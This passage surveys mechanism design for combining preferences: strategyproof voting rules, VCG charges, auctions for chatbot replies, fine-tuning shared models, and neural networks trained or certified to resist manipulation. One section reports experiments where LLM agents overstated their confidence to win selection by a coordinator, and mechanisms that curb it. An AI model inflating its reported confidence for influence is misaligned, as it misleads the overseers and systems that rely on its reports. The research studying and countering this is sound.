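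The paper also proposes maximising total welfare subject to a minimum for each person, by giving extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below it. If the minimum is the highest level that everyone can reach at once, this becomes the max-min rule with ties broken by total welfare, which satisfies strong Pareto, unlike max-min alone. But the proposed rule isn't strategyproof, because when everyone is above the minimum anyway, it maximises the sum of reported rewards, and a person can gain by exaggerating.

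### Weaker notions of strategyproofness

One way to weaken Gibbard's requirement is to assume that voters don't know exactly how others will vote. In a result that Leung and colleagues credit to McLennan, each voter believes that the others' rankings are independent draws from one distribution, and honesty must be best for every such distribution. With at least three candidates, a rule that meets this weaker condition, treats voters alike and is Pareto efficient must still be a random dictatorship.

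Leung and colleagues show that a strategyproof rule must be close to a random dictatorship even if it is only almost efficient. Their efficiency condition requires only that each candidate win with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ in at least one profile where every voter ranks that candidate first. The candidates' chances of winning must then be within a fixed multiple of $\varepsilon$ of those under a random dictatorship, and this multiple doesn't grow with the number of voters.

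Brandt and Lederer (2024), in *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice*, obtain much stronger positive results by changing what counts as a successful lie. Gibbard's definition, which they call strong strategyproofness, forbids any lie that helps the voter under at least one reward function that fits the voter's ranking, while weak strategyproofness forbids only lies that help under all such functions.

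Suppose a rule gives each candidate a chance of winning proportional to the square of its number of first-place votes. Three voters rank $a$ first, two rank $b$ first, and the last voter ranks $c$ first, $b$ second and $a$ third. The chances for $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 9/14, 4/14 and 1/14, or about 64%, 29% and 7%. If the last voter claims to rank $b$ first, $a$ and $b$ each win half the time.

| The last voter's rewards for $c$, $b$ and $a$ | Expected reward if honest | Expected reward after the lie |
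|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.9, 0 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| 1, 0.1, 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The lie helps under the first set of rewards and hurts under the second. The rule therefore violates strong strategyproofness, but this lie does not violate the weak version. Brandt and Lederer prove that no lie does under this rule or a large class of similar ones. With tenth powers instead of squares, $a$ would win about 98% of the time, so such rules can come very close to electing the candidate with the most first-place votes.

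Some weakly strategyproof rules always elect a candidate who beats every other by majority vote, if there is one, whereas a random dictatorship often does not. Brandt and Lederer do not find a rule with both properties that is also fully ex post efficient. They prove that none exists among rules that draw with equal chances from a set of candidates, but other such rules can keep the chance of electing a dominated candidate as low as the designer likes.

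If voters may be indifferent between candidates, no rule can be even weakly strategyproof while being ex ante efficient and treating all voters alike and all candidates alike.

The weak version gives little protection against lying by voters who know how much they value each outcome. The last voter in the example knows whether $b$ is worth 0.9 or 0.1 to them, and has good reason to lie if it is worth 0.9.

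### Whether to let chance decide

The strongest practical argument for random dictatorship is that it gives minorities a share of the decisions. If 10% of people disagree with the rest on every query, they get their way on about 10% of queries, while a majority vote would always overrule them. People also only need to state what they would choose, and they have no reason to lie about it.

Chance matters less when a system makes many small decisions. A person who uses a chatbot thousands of times will get roughly the average result, and a single model can provide that average without a lottery. A single large decision, such as which patient receives a kidney, has no repeated outcomes to average. Brandt and Lederer criticise random dictatorships for the large variance in their results and for failing to find good compromises.

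A random dictatorship also gives power to people with extreme views. Suppose one labeller in a thousand prefers a dangerous answer to a safe one. A system that follows a random labeller would give the dangerous answer about 1,000 times in a million such queries, while a majority vote would never give it. The designer can remove dangerous answers before anyone votes, but then somebody has to decide which answers are dangerous.

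The value of strategyproofness also depends on how often people would otherwise lie. The first version of *Algorithmic Impact* says misreporting is not yet a major issue for chatbots, but predicts that it will matter more as AI systems make higher-stakes decisions. If people report honestly anyway, a designer can maximise the sum of their rewards and avoid the losses of 16% to 42% measured in the four datasets.

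## Charging parties for their influence

When a rule maximises the sum of reported rewards, parties lie because exaggerating carries no penalty. If they can pay money, a designer can still maximise the sum but charge parties for their influence on the outcome. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule picks the outcome with the highest reported total and charges each party the loss that its presence causes the others. The economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed it in separate papers between 1961 and 1973.

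### The charge and why honesty pays

Write $r_j$ for party $j$'s reported rewards and $x^*$ for the outcome with the highest reported total. Party $i$ pays

$$c_i = \max_{x \in X} \sum_{j \neq i} r_j(x) \;-\; \sum_{j \neq i} r_j(x^*).$$

Party $i$'s charge is the best total the others could have had without party $i$, minus the total they actually get. It is never negative, and it is zero if the others would have chosen $x^*$ anyway.

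The proof of strategyproofness assumes that reward and money add up, so that a party with reward $u_i(x)$ that pays $c_i$ ends up with $u_i(x) - c_i$. Economists call such preferences quasi-linear. Party $i$ then ends up with

$$u_i(x^*) + \sum_{j \neq i} r_j(x^*) \;-\; \max_{x \in X} \sum_{j \neq i} r_j(x).$$

Party $i$'s report does not affect the maximum at the end. It affects the rest only by changing $x^*$, and the rest is the total that the rule maximises when party $i$ is honest. So party $i$ cannot gain by lying, whatever the others report.

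In the two-labeller example, the rule picks $a$ if both labellers are honest. Without labeller 1, the rule would still pick $a$, so labeller 1 pays nothing. Without labeller 2, it would pick $b$, which is worth 3/4 to labeller 1, whereas $a$ is worth 1/2, so labeller 2 pays the difference of 1/4.

| | Action | Labeller 1 pays | Labeller 1 ends up with | Labeller 2 pays | Labeller 2 ends up with |
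|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | $a$ | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Labeller 1 reports (1, −1) | $b$ | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

Labeller 1's earlier lie still changes the action to $b$, but labeller 1 now pays 1/2 to gain only 1/4 in extra reward. Labeller 2 can't lower its payment by understating its preference either. Any report that puts $a$ ahead of $b$ by more than 1/4 leads to $a$ and the same payment, while a weaker report leads to $b$, which leaves labeller 2 with nothing.

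### The money left over

Once parties can pay, an outcome consists of an action and a list of payments, and weak Pareto is a much stronger condition. If the parties' total after payments could be any higher, they could share the difference and all be better off. Weak Pareto therefore requires choosing the action with the highest total and wasting no money.

VCG picks the right action but collects 1/4 in the example. If the designer destroys that money, both labellers would do better splitting it equally, with 5/8 and 3/8 instead of 1/2 and 1/4. So VCG is another strategyproof rule that violates weak Pareto. Dictatorship also violates it once payments are possible. If labeller 1 dictates the action and picks $b$, the labellers get 3/4 and 0. Labeller 2 could pay labeller 1 3/8 to accept $a$, leaving them with 7/8 and 1/8.

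Returning the money to the labellers restores the incentive to lie. Suppose the designer splits it equally between them. Labeller 2's charge equals the amount by which labeller 1 claims to prefer $b$. If labeller 1 reports (1, −0.48), that amount rises from 0.25 to 0.49. The action is still $a$, but labeller 1's share of the money rises from 0.125 to 0.245.

Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in 1979 that no refund solves this in general. When parties may value the outcomes in any way, a strategyproof rule that always maximises the total cannot also have payments that add up to zero (Nath and Sandholm, 2016, *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains*).

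The case of two parties and two actions has a short proof. Let $g_i$ be the amount by which party $i$ prefers $b$ to $a$, which is negative if it prefers $a$, and suppose that it can be any number between −2 and 2. *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* (2016) cites the classic result that every efficient and strategyproof rule is a Groves rule, which means that its charges differ from VCG's only by amounts that depend on the other parties' reports. Party 1 must therefore pay some amount $h_1(g_2)$ when $a$ wins and $h_1(g_2) - g_2$ when $b$ wins, and likewise for party 2. If the payments add up to zero, then

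$$h_1(g_2) + h_2(g_1) = \max(g_1 + g_2,\, 0).$$

Now let each $g_i$ be either 1 or −1. If we add the equations for the two profiles where the parties agree, and separately add those for the two where they disagree, the left-hand sides are equal, because each $h$ term appears once in each sum. But the right-hand sides add up to 2 in the first case and 0 in the second, which is a contradiction.

So if the parties' money must stay among them, no strategyproof rule satisfies weak Pareto on this domain. The impossibility can fail on narrower domains, and *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* identifies some auctions of several objects where it does.

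Nath and Sandholm study rules whose payments must balance, assuming that rewards lie in a bounded interval and that the rule doesn't use chance or favour any outcome by name. Every such rule that is strategyproof must have a "sink", a party whose report the rule ignores. The sink can safely receive the money because it can't affect how much the others pay. With two labellers, this makes the other labeller a dictator. With more parties, the loss is small. If each party's rewards lie between 0 and 1, ignoring one party lowers the total by at most 1, so with 100 parties the average loss is at most 0.01. On data from two real applications, the loss from a simple randomised version was 5 to 100 times smaller than its worst case.

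Another approach is to refund only part of the money, giving each party an amount it can't influence. Suppose three parties value a single slot at 10, 8 and 6. Under VCG, the first party wins and pays 8. The designer can refund each party a third of what the rule would have collected without that party, which is 2, 2 and about 2.67. This returns about 6.67 of the 8, and honest reporting is still optimal. It doesn't help our two labellers, because either one would pay nothing without the other, so both refunds would be zero.

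Weakening strategyproofness to Bayesian incentive compatibility removes the conflict in many settings. A mechanism published in 1979 by Kenneth Arrow, and by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, pays each party the total reward that the others can expect given that party's report. The other parties fund this payment in equal shares, so the payments balance. A party's report doesn't affect its share of the others' payments, so honesty is best on average. Kikuchi and Koriyama's theorem left only dictatorships because it excludes payments. To use the mechanism, though, the designer must know how likely different preferences are, and some parties may expect to lose by taking part. *Perceptions and Truth* (2013) cites a result by Myerson that, in simple exchange, no rule of this kind can be efficient, balance its payments and leave every party willing to join.

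A company that sells influence over its model can avoid most of this by keeping the money. The company is then the sink for the payments, so nothing is wasted if we count it among those who benefit.

### Groups that share a fine-tuned model

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers groups that share one language model, such as departments in a company or hospitals in a city. Each group reports a reward model and its number of members. The provider trains the language model to maximise the groups' total reward, weighted by group size, minus a penalty for moving away from the initial model.

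Without payments, a group that gives every response a positive reward and isn't indifferent between them can always gain by lowering its score for the response it likes least. Suppose two groups with one member each value two responses at (1, 0.4) and (0.4, 1), and the initial model gives each response half the time. If both groups report honestly, training leaves these probabilities unchanged, and group 1 gets 0.7. If group 1 instead reports (1, 0), then under the usual penalty, KL divergence with a weight of 1, the trained model gives the first response 60% of the time, and group 1 gets 0.76.

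Sun and colleagues add VCG charges and count the training penalty as part of the other groups' interests. Group 1 then pays 0.04 if it is honest and 0.12 if it lies, so honesty leaves it with 0.66 and lying with 0.64. They prove that honesty about both rewards and group size is always optimal, that no honest group ends up below zero, and that charges are never negative. If the provider measures each reward with an error of at most ε, a group of $w$ members can gain at most 2$w$ε by misreporting its reward model.

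Computing the exact charges requires one extra training run per group, with that group left out. The provider could instead search only among checkpoints saved during the main run, but each group's report influences those checkpoints, so the guarantee no longer holds strictly. Stopping the extra runs early keeps the guarantee but can produce negative charges.

The tests used Llama-2 7B and two simulated groups, which cared about harmlessness and humour in one task and about the quality and faithfulness of summaries in the other. Sun and colleagues tried inflating a group's size and exaggerating its differences from the other group. Both lies benefited the group only when there were no charges. The theorem already predicts that charges remove the benefit, so the more informative result is that such simple lies can shift a real model enough to be worthwhile.

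### Advertisers who bid for a chatbot's reply

Charging for influence is already normal in advertising. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, design MOSAIC, an auction in which advertisers pay to influence a chatbot's reply. Each advertiser reports a reward function or supplies its own language model, from which the auction can infer one. The platform wants a high total reward for advertisers, but also to stay close to a reference model that serves the user.

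Ordinary VCG requires the exact optimum, which is infeasible to find among all possible replies. If the platform uses an approximation, an advertiser may gain by lying. MOSAIC instead generates a list of candidate replies, scores them using the advertisers' reports and draws one at random, favouring those with higher scores. This lottery exactly maximizes the platform's objective among all lotteries over the list. The charges, which Soumalias and colleagues derive from a method by Jean-Charles Rochet, amount to VCG charges for this smaller problem. Each advertiser therefore does best by reporting honestly, even if the list is short and its best reply is poor.

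An advertiser that values every candidate reply at zero or more never expects to lose money overall. One that values some replies below zero may expect a loss even if it stays out of the auction, because the chatbot can still give a reply that hurts its business.

Soumalias and colleagues tested the auction on 1,250 synthetic cases (50 user queries with 25 random seeds each), with two invented advertisers per query and Llama-2-7b-chat as the reference model. When the prompt for generating candidate replies mentioned the advertisers, an auction with 20 candidates came close to the estimated performance of the unrestricted optimum. Advertisers also gained on average, even after their payments. But the user submits no report and is represented only by the reference model. If that model represents users badly, a reply can score well on the platform's objective even though the user would gladly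 give it up.

### Labellers who report probabilities

In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea to labellers. Each labeller reports how strongly they favour each answer as a list of probabilities, such as (0.6, 0.4), and wants the combined list to be close to their own.

In their example, one labeller assigns probabilities (0.6, 0.4) to two answers, and all the others assign (0.2, 0.8). The rule takes the lowest probability reported for each answer and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives (1/3, 2/3) if everyone reports truthfully. If the first labeller instead reports (13/15, 2/15), the result is (0.6, 0.4), which matches its own belief.

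Park and colleagues choose the combined list that minimises the total distance from the reports, and charge each labeller for the extra distance their report causes the others. They prove that honest reporting is then optimal and that the rule maximises the labellers' total welfare. With a suitable measure of distance, the rule gives several standard formulas for combining probabilities, including the geometric mean. Their experiments on summaries of Reddit posts tested reward models and aggregation methods but not the charges, so there is no evidence yet on how labellers would respond to them.

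### LLM agents that compete for attention

In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how AI agents report their confidence when doing so can bring them influence. Six agents, based on Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro models, each propose an answer and state how confident they are that it is relevant. A coordinator uses the two agents that state the highest confidence. Overstating confidence therefore works like inflating a bid, although the agents don't bid money.

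Zhou and colleagues recorded each agent's confidence on 200 web-search queries, then asked for it again under different payoffs. When agents were rewarded only for being selected, they reported confidence 0.218 higher on average than when asked again neutrally. Of those whose original confidence was too low for selection, 95.8% now reported enough to pass the cutoff.

A common remedy is a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest average score for reporting an honest probability. This reduced the average inflation to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed the cutoff. Under the score used, the penalty grows with the square of the error, so overstating confidence by 0.1 loses only 0.01. An agent just below the cutoff can win a whole slot with a lie of that size.

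The mechanism cancels the direct benefit of selection and gives selected agents credit if their answers prove relevant. It also applies the VCG charge and a proper score. Suppose three agents have honest confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and there are two slots, each worth 1. If the third agent claims 0.8, it displaces the second and pays 0.7, but expects only 0.5 in credit. It therefore expects to lose 0.2, plus 0.09 from the score. The coordinator checks only a random sample of answers and scales up the credits to compensate, which leaves the average payoff unchanged.

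Zhou and colleagues prove that an agent maximises its expected payoff only by reporting honestly. To test the mechanism on real models, they gave agents a tool that listed the expected payoff of every possible report.

| Payoff, with the tool | Average distance from original confidence | Agents crossing the cutoff | Same ranked selection as honest reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper score alone | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% |
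| Proper score, selection benefit cancelled | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Full mechanism with VCG charge | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

Most of the improvement came from cancelling the selection benefit, and the VCG charge made the selection slightly less accurate here. The charge helped in simulations where agents calculated their payoffs with some error. At one noise level, the share of errors that changed the selection fell from 18.6% to 11.2% with the charge.

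This is good evidence that LLM agents exaggerate when it benefits them and mostly stop when they can see that it doesn't. We don't know whether they would stop without the tool, because Zhou and colleagues didn't test the full mechanism without it. Under the proper score alone, more agents crossed the cutoff with the tool than without it, which suggests that help with calculating payoffs also helps agents lie when lying benefits them.

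The guarantee also requires the platform to know exactly what selection is worth to an agent. When that figure was off by 5%, the full mechanism reproduced the honest selection in only 46.5% of simulated cases, and the version without the VCG charge did so in about 15%. When the coordinator checked a tenth of the answers, the variance of payments was 15 to 30 times as high as with full checking.

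### Wealth, collusion and paid labellers

VCG measures a preference by what a party would pay, so wealth counts as well as need. Someone who would pay 100 for a trivial improvement outweighs someone who can raise only 20 to avoid serious harm. The students who needed information about the Pell Grant would be at a disadvantage in such an auction. The proof also fails when a party's budget is too limited. If labeller 2 has only 0.1 to spend, it can't pay the 1/4 it would owe for an honest report, even though $a$ is worth 1/2 to it.

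Parties who collude can avoid the charge. Suppose there are two labellers like labeller 1, who each prefer $b$ by 1/4, and two like labeller 2, who each prefer $a$ by 1/2. If all are honest, $a$ wins. If both labellers who prefer $b$ claim to prefer it by 2, $b$ wins by 4 to 1. Neither pays anything, because $b$ would still win by 2 to 1 if either one's report were removed. Had only one of them lied, that labeller would have paid 3/4 for a gain of 1/4. A single person with two accounts can do the same, so the rule depends on verifying identities. Zhou and colleagues list collusion and balanced payments among the open problems for their own mechanism.

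Labellers are also used to being paid for their work. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could tax them or a company could adjust their pay. In principle, a company could subtract the charge from a fixed fee, since a fixed fee doesn't affect the incentive to be honest. But it would have to explain to workers why they earned less for an answer that changed the result.

A more basic difficulty is that VCG elicits what a party wants for itself, and most paid labellers have little stake in how the model behaves. Labellers with no stake value every output equally, so their honest report under VCG is indifference, which gives the developers no useful information. If they instead carefully judge which answer is better for users, they risk a charge whenever that judgement changes the outcome. The charges make more sense for advertisers or client organisations, which want something from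 the model and can say what it is worth to them.

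## Neural networks trained to be strategyproof

VCG charges work when the designer wants the highest total reward. A seller usually wants revenue instead, and nobody knows which strategyproof auction earns the most, even for two bidders and two items. Since 2017, researchers have searched for such rules by training neural networks. The network takes the parties' reports and returns an outcome, including any payments. Training adjusts its parameters to improve the designer's objective and reduce regret, the most a party could gain by misreporting.

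### A penalty on regret

Under the mean rule, if three parties have ideal points 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, the outcome is 0.5 when everyone reports honestly. If each party cares only about the distance between the outcome and its ideal point, party 1's best lie is to report 0, which moves the mean to 0.433 and gains it 0.067. Party 2 gains 0.1 by reporting 0.1, and party 3 gains 0.033 by reporting 1. The average regret is about 0.067.

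Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, turned this quantity into a training signal for a network called RegretNet. Let $J$ be the designer's objective, averaged over a sample of profiles, and let $\hat r_i$ be party $i$'s estimated average regret on the same sample. The network minimises

$$-J + \sum_i \lambda_i\, \hat r_i + \frac{\rho}{2}\Big(\sum_i \hat r_i\Big)^2,$$

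where $\lambda_i$ and $\rho$ set the price of regret. In RegretNet, $J$ is revenue. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of 128 profiles from the assumed distribution of preferences.
2. For each party in each profile, take a false report and improve it in 25 small steps, each in the direction that raises the party's true reward fastest. The other reports stay fixed.
3. Treat the gain from the resulting lie as the party's regret, and adjust the network to lower the loss.
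4. After every 100 batches, raise each $\lambda_i$ by $\rho$ times party $i$'s estimated regret.

The last step makes regret more expensive the longer it persists.

The next table shows this loss for four simple rules at the profile above. The objective is to minimise total distance, and $\rho$ and every $\lambda_i$ are 1.

| Rule | Outcome | Total distance | Total regret | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
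| Mean | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.02 |
| Median | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Always 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.35 | 0 | 1.35 |

The penalty is zero for the median and for both constants, including 0.95, which is inefficient, so only the objective distinguishes them. Pareto efficiency must therefore come from the objective or from the network's architecture.

Revenue is a poor objective for this purpose. If a single bidder's value for an item is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a seller earns the most by charging 0.5. A bidder who values the item at 0.3 then doesn't buy it, even though both the bidder and the seller would gain from a sale at 0.1.

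### What RegretNet achieved

Dütting and colleagues first tested RegretNet on auctions with known solutions. With one bidder and two items, each worth between 0 and 1, the best possible strategyproof revenue is 0.550. RegretNet earned 0.554, which was possible only because its average regret, though below 0.001, was not zero. With two bidders and two items, it earned 0.878, while the best strategyproof auction from an earlier computer search earned 0.862.

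Linear programming, the older method, handles every possible report explicitly. For two bidders and three items, with only five possible values per item, it needed about four million constraints and took 69 hours. RegretNet took about nine hours and allowed any value between 0 and 1.

These revenue figures assume bidders bid honestly. If the inner search misses a profitable lie, the measured regret is too low, and the seller may not collect that revenue.

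### Lies that the search misses

A search can miss a lie by stopping too soon. Suppose a search for party 1's best lie under the mean rule starts from the honest report of 0.2 with a step size of 0.001. The mean moves only a third as far as the report, so each step lowers the report by about 0.00033. After 300 steps the report is 0.1 and the gain is 0.033, half of the true regret. In a large network, a search can also get stuck at a lie that no small change improves.

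*Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters. Published models had used very different searches. RegretNet's evaluation used 1,000 random starting points with 2,000 steps each. ALGnet, which trains an auction against a second network that proposes lies, used 300 starting points and 300 steps. RegretFormer, introduced in *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (Ivanov, Safiulin and colleagues, 2022), used a single starting point.

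You and colleagues instead first found the best lie about each item separately by trying 1,000 values, then refined combinations of these lies. The table gives their results for three bidders and ten items.

| Model | Regret with the original search | Regret with the better search | Revenue if bidders are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.00162 | 0.00162 | 5.54 |
| ALGnet | 0.00156 | 0.00473 | 5.55 |
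| RegretFormer | 0.00517 | 0.36580 | 6.18 |

RegretFormer's regret was about 71 times the original estimate. In one auction with two bidders and two items, the estimate rose from 0.00004 to 0.018, a more than 400-fold increase. RegretFormer's revenue had looked 12% higher than RegretNet's, but bidders have little reason to be honest when regret is that high.

ALGnet's original estimate was wrong. A full search isn't needed to show this, since a bidder could gain 0.00217 by lying about just one item. RegretNet's figures mostly held up, though its regret rose from 0.00472 to 0.00525 with five bidders.

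The better search is also faster. For ALGnet with five bidders and ten items, it took 1.2 hours to reach an estimate that otherwise took 217 hours. But it still gives only a lower bound on regret, because there may be a more profitable lie than the best one it finds.

### Networks that are truthful by construction

Some architectures need no search because they cannot represent a manipulable rule. Dütting and colleagues also proposed RochetNet, which sells to a single bidder. Its parameters describe a menu in which option $k$ gives the bidder a list $a_k$ of chances of getting each item, at a price $p_k$. If the bidder reports values $v$, the rule picks the option with the highest

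$$a_k \cdot v - p_k,$$

or sells nothing if every option is worth less than zero. Suppose the menu offers either of two items for 0.67 or both for 0.86. A bidder who values them at 0.5 and 0.6 gets both and is left with 0.24. No report could lead to anything better, because the menu doesn't depend on the report. Training changes the options and prices to raise revenue, but honesty remains optimal throughout.

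With several bidders, each needs a menu that depends on the others' bids, and two bidders may choose the same item. *GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) trains such menus and then adjusts the prices to prevent these conflicts. Wang, Jiang and Parkes describe it as the first general method for learning exactly strategyproof auctions with several bidders and items. It covers bidders who add up the values of their items and bidders who want only one. GemNet earned more revenue than all the earlier strategyproof methods in their tests.

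For choosing a point on a scale, MoulinNet builds on Moulin's generalised medians. For each group $S$ of parties, the network learns a number $\alpha_S$, which is the outcome when the members of $S$ report 1 and everyone else reports 0. Its layers ensure that adding a party to a group never lowers this number. The outcome for peaks $p_1, \dots, p_n$ is then

$$f(p) = \max_S\, \min\big\{\alpha_S,\ \min_{i \in S} p_i\big\}.$$

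For the empty group, only $\alpha_S$ counts. With three parties, setting $\alpha_S = 1$ for groups of two or more and 0 for smaller groups gives the ordinary median. *Mechanism Design for Wireless Powered Spatial Crowdsourcing Networks* (2020) uses a similar network for each coordinate separately to position a mobile base station.

The architecture secures truthfulness but not efficiency. Training could set every $\alpha_S$ to 0.95, which brings back the inefficient constant rule.

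In *Large Language Models for Multi-Facility Location Mechanism Design*, Thach, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared MoulinNet with a version of RegretNet for placing facilities such as clinics, where each party cares only about the nearest one. With five parties and one facility, the median is optimal, with an average distance of 0.200, and both networks came within 1% of that. With two facilities, neither network beat the best simple rule that always uses the same two positions in the sorted list of reports. That rule's average distance was 0.084, compared with 0.085 for RegretNet and 0.104 for MoulinNet. RegretNet also had regret of 0.003. Learning helped more when one party counted five times as much as each of the others. MoulinNet's weighted average distance was then 0.054, compared with 0.070 for the best simple rule.

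### Certifying a network after training

A designer can also train a flexible network and then check it exactly. *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (Curry, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) rebuilds RegretNet from units that either pass on their input (on) or output zero (off). The network is linear once we know which units are on, so a solver can search over the on–off patterns to find a bidder's best lie at a given profile and prove that no better one exists.

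For one network with two bidders and two items, gradient search estimated average regret at 0.009, while the exact figure was 0.014. Across all the networks, gradient search found between 53% and 84% of the exact regret. Each certificate took between a fraction of a second and half a minute on average, but it covers only one profile of true values, so certifying thousands of profiles still leaves infinitely many unchecked.

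*Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (Guo, Liu and Conitzer, 2026) covers every profile at once for single-item auctions. Such an auction can be strategyproof only if a winner who raises its bid still wins. If a bidder would win with a bid of 0.5 but lose with 0.6, it may do better by bidding 0.5 when its true value is 0.6. If the allocation meets this condition, charging the winner its lowest winning bid makes honest bidding optimal.

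Their solver looks for any profile at which a higher bid turns a winner into a loser. When it finds one, they retrain the network on it or raise the price that the bidder must meet. In one set of tests, the resulting auctions earned on average 0.26% less than an upper bound that may be unreachable for any strategyproof auction. A version of RegretNet that they repaired in the same way earned 2.7% less than the bound. The exact check is feasible only for very small networks, but Guo and colleagues found that the small size helped training, because a small network cannot reproduce the fine irregularities that make the auction it imitates manipulable.

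Exact checking also works for rules that are not neural networks. *Search and Verification for Strategyproof Facility Location on Metric Graphs* (Rogowski and Dziubiński, 2026) studies parties who live along a network of roads and want a facility nearby. Its rules choose randomly among simple rules, such as dictatorships, with probabilities that depend on the reports. A finite set of calculations either proves that a rule is strategyproof at every profile or finds a lie that benefits the party who tells it.

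Rogowski and Dziubiński judge a rule by its approximation ratio, the largest factor by which its expected total distance exceeds the lowest possible one. Constant rules have an infinite ratio, because the lowest total is zero when all parties live at the same place. A finite ratio therefore requires unanimity. For three parties on a loop, they certified a strategyproof rule with a ratio of 1.107 and proved that no strategyproof rule can go below 1.059. Random dictatorship guarantees only 1.333. Language models wrote the programs that searched for these rules, but the guarantee comes from the exact check.

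### Learned voting rules

Networks can also learn voting rules, where parties submit rankings and pay nothing. In *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2024) trained three kinds of network to copy well-known rules, including Borda count. The networks often picked the right winner but violated principles that the original rules satisfy. Adding training examples that illustrated a principle did not fix this. Penalising violations directly worked better and produced rules unlike the well-known ones.

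*What Voting Rules Actually Do* (2025) reports a similar improvement for committee elections. A network trained on a list of axioms violated them less often on average than any existing rule in the comparison, but more often than the theoretical minimum. A low violation rate is weaker than satisfying an axiom, which requires no violations at any profile.

Training does not get round the impossibility theorems for voting rules, with or without lotteries, because they apply however a designer obtained the rule.

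How much voters can manipulate a network depends on what it has learned. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes that networks trained to predict winners often behave like Borda count, even when they were supposed to copy another rule. With two voters, three candidates and alphabetical tie-breaking, a network that copies Borda count exactly lets a voter gain by lying in 14 of the 36 profiles.

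Adversarial training, which exposes the network to manipulated votes, can make successful lies rarer. *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs* (2026) takes this approach and notes that manipulability depends on how much a voter knows about the other votes. Lies that rarely succeed when voters are poorly informed may succeed more often once polls are available.

### What low regret guarantees

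RegretNet penalizes average regret, whereas ε-strategyproofness limits the gain from lying at every profile. Average regret can be 0.001 even when a party can gain 0.1 at 1% of profiles. The same kind of party may benefit each time. If 1% of bidders have unusual preferences and can always gain 0.1 by lying, the average can still be 0.001, but those bidders always have an incentive to lie.

The measure is conservative in one respect, because it assumes that a liar knows all the other reports before choosing a lie. A bidder who knows only the distribution of those reports can gain on average at most the regret for its own type of preferences by lying.

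Dütting and colleagues prove that average regret on new profiles is close to average regret on the training sample if the sample is large enough. For a network of fixed size, the gap shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of training profiles. The theorem assumes that new profiles come from the training distribution, and it concerns exact regret, so it doesn't correct for a search that misses the best misreports.

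That assumption can fail when parties lie. Suppose a party gains by lying only when another party reports more than 0.95, which honest parties rarely do. Average regret is then low. But if some parties begin to exaggerate, such reports become common, and the others also gain by lying.

A change in the number or importance of the parties can have the same effect. Thach and colleagues used a language model to write rules as short programs, and one rule for two facilities had no measured regret. It splits the sorted reports in half and places a facility at the weighted median of each half. They selected this rule in a setting with five parties, where it always chose the first and fourth reports in sorted order, which is strategyproof. Now suppose there are six parties at 0, 1/13, 10/13, 11/13, 12/13 and 1, and the first three have weight 5 and the others weight 1. The rule places the facilities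 at 1/13 and 12/13. The third party can report a point just above 11/13, which moves the second facility there and nearly halves the party's distance to the nearest facility. Thach and colleagues could find this flaw by reading the program, which would be much harder with a neural network.

Low regret also doesn't limit the harm that a lie does to others. Suppose a rule picks the option with the highest sum of reported rewards, each between 0 and 1. Labeller 1 values $x$ at 0.501 and $y$ at 0.5, and labeller 2 values them at 0 and 0.9. With honest reports, $y$ wins by 1.4 to 0.501. If labeller 1 reports 1 for $x$ and 0 for $y$, $x$ wins by 1 to 0.9. Labeller 1 gains only 0.001, while labeller 2 loses 0.9.

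Low regret alone does not guarantee even approximate Pareto efficiency. A constant rule, for example, has zero regret because it ignores reports, but it can be far from efficient. For an onto rule on a single scale, however, exact strategyproofness implies efficiency. An approximate version of this result holds if parties care about how far the outcome is from their preferred point and no party can ever gain more than ε by misreporting.

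To see why, suppose the rule picks a point $x$ at some profile. Start with all $n$ parties reporting $x$, and switch them one at a time to their reports in that profile. No switch can bring the outcome closer to $x$ by more than ε, because a party with its peak at $x$ would then gain more than ε by lying. The final outcome is $x$, so the outcome when all parties report $x$ is within $n$ε of $x$.

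Now suppose the outcome lies below every peak, and the parties switch one at a time to a shared peak $t$ that is slightly more than ε below the lowest real peak. As long as the outcome is below $t$, no switch can raise it by more than ε. A larger rise would benefit the party that switched, unless the outcome jumped far past that party's real peak. In that case, a party with its peak at $t$ would gain more than ε by switching back. After all the switches, the outcome is within $n$ε of $t$. The original outcome was therefore at most $(2n+1)$ε below the lowest real peak, and the same argument applies above the highest. With three parties and ε = 0.01, the rule can miss the efficient range by at most 0.07.

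Low average regret gives no such protection. Suppose a rule picks the median of three peaks in [0, 1], except that it picks 0 when all three lie within 0.001 of one another. This rule is onto. A party can gain by lying only if the other two peaks are within 0.001 of each other, which happens less than 0.2% of the time if peaks are independent and uniform. No party can gain more than 1, so average regret is below 0.002. Yet the rule picks 0 when all three parties want 1, so it is not Pareto efficient.

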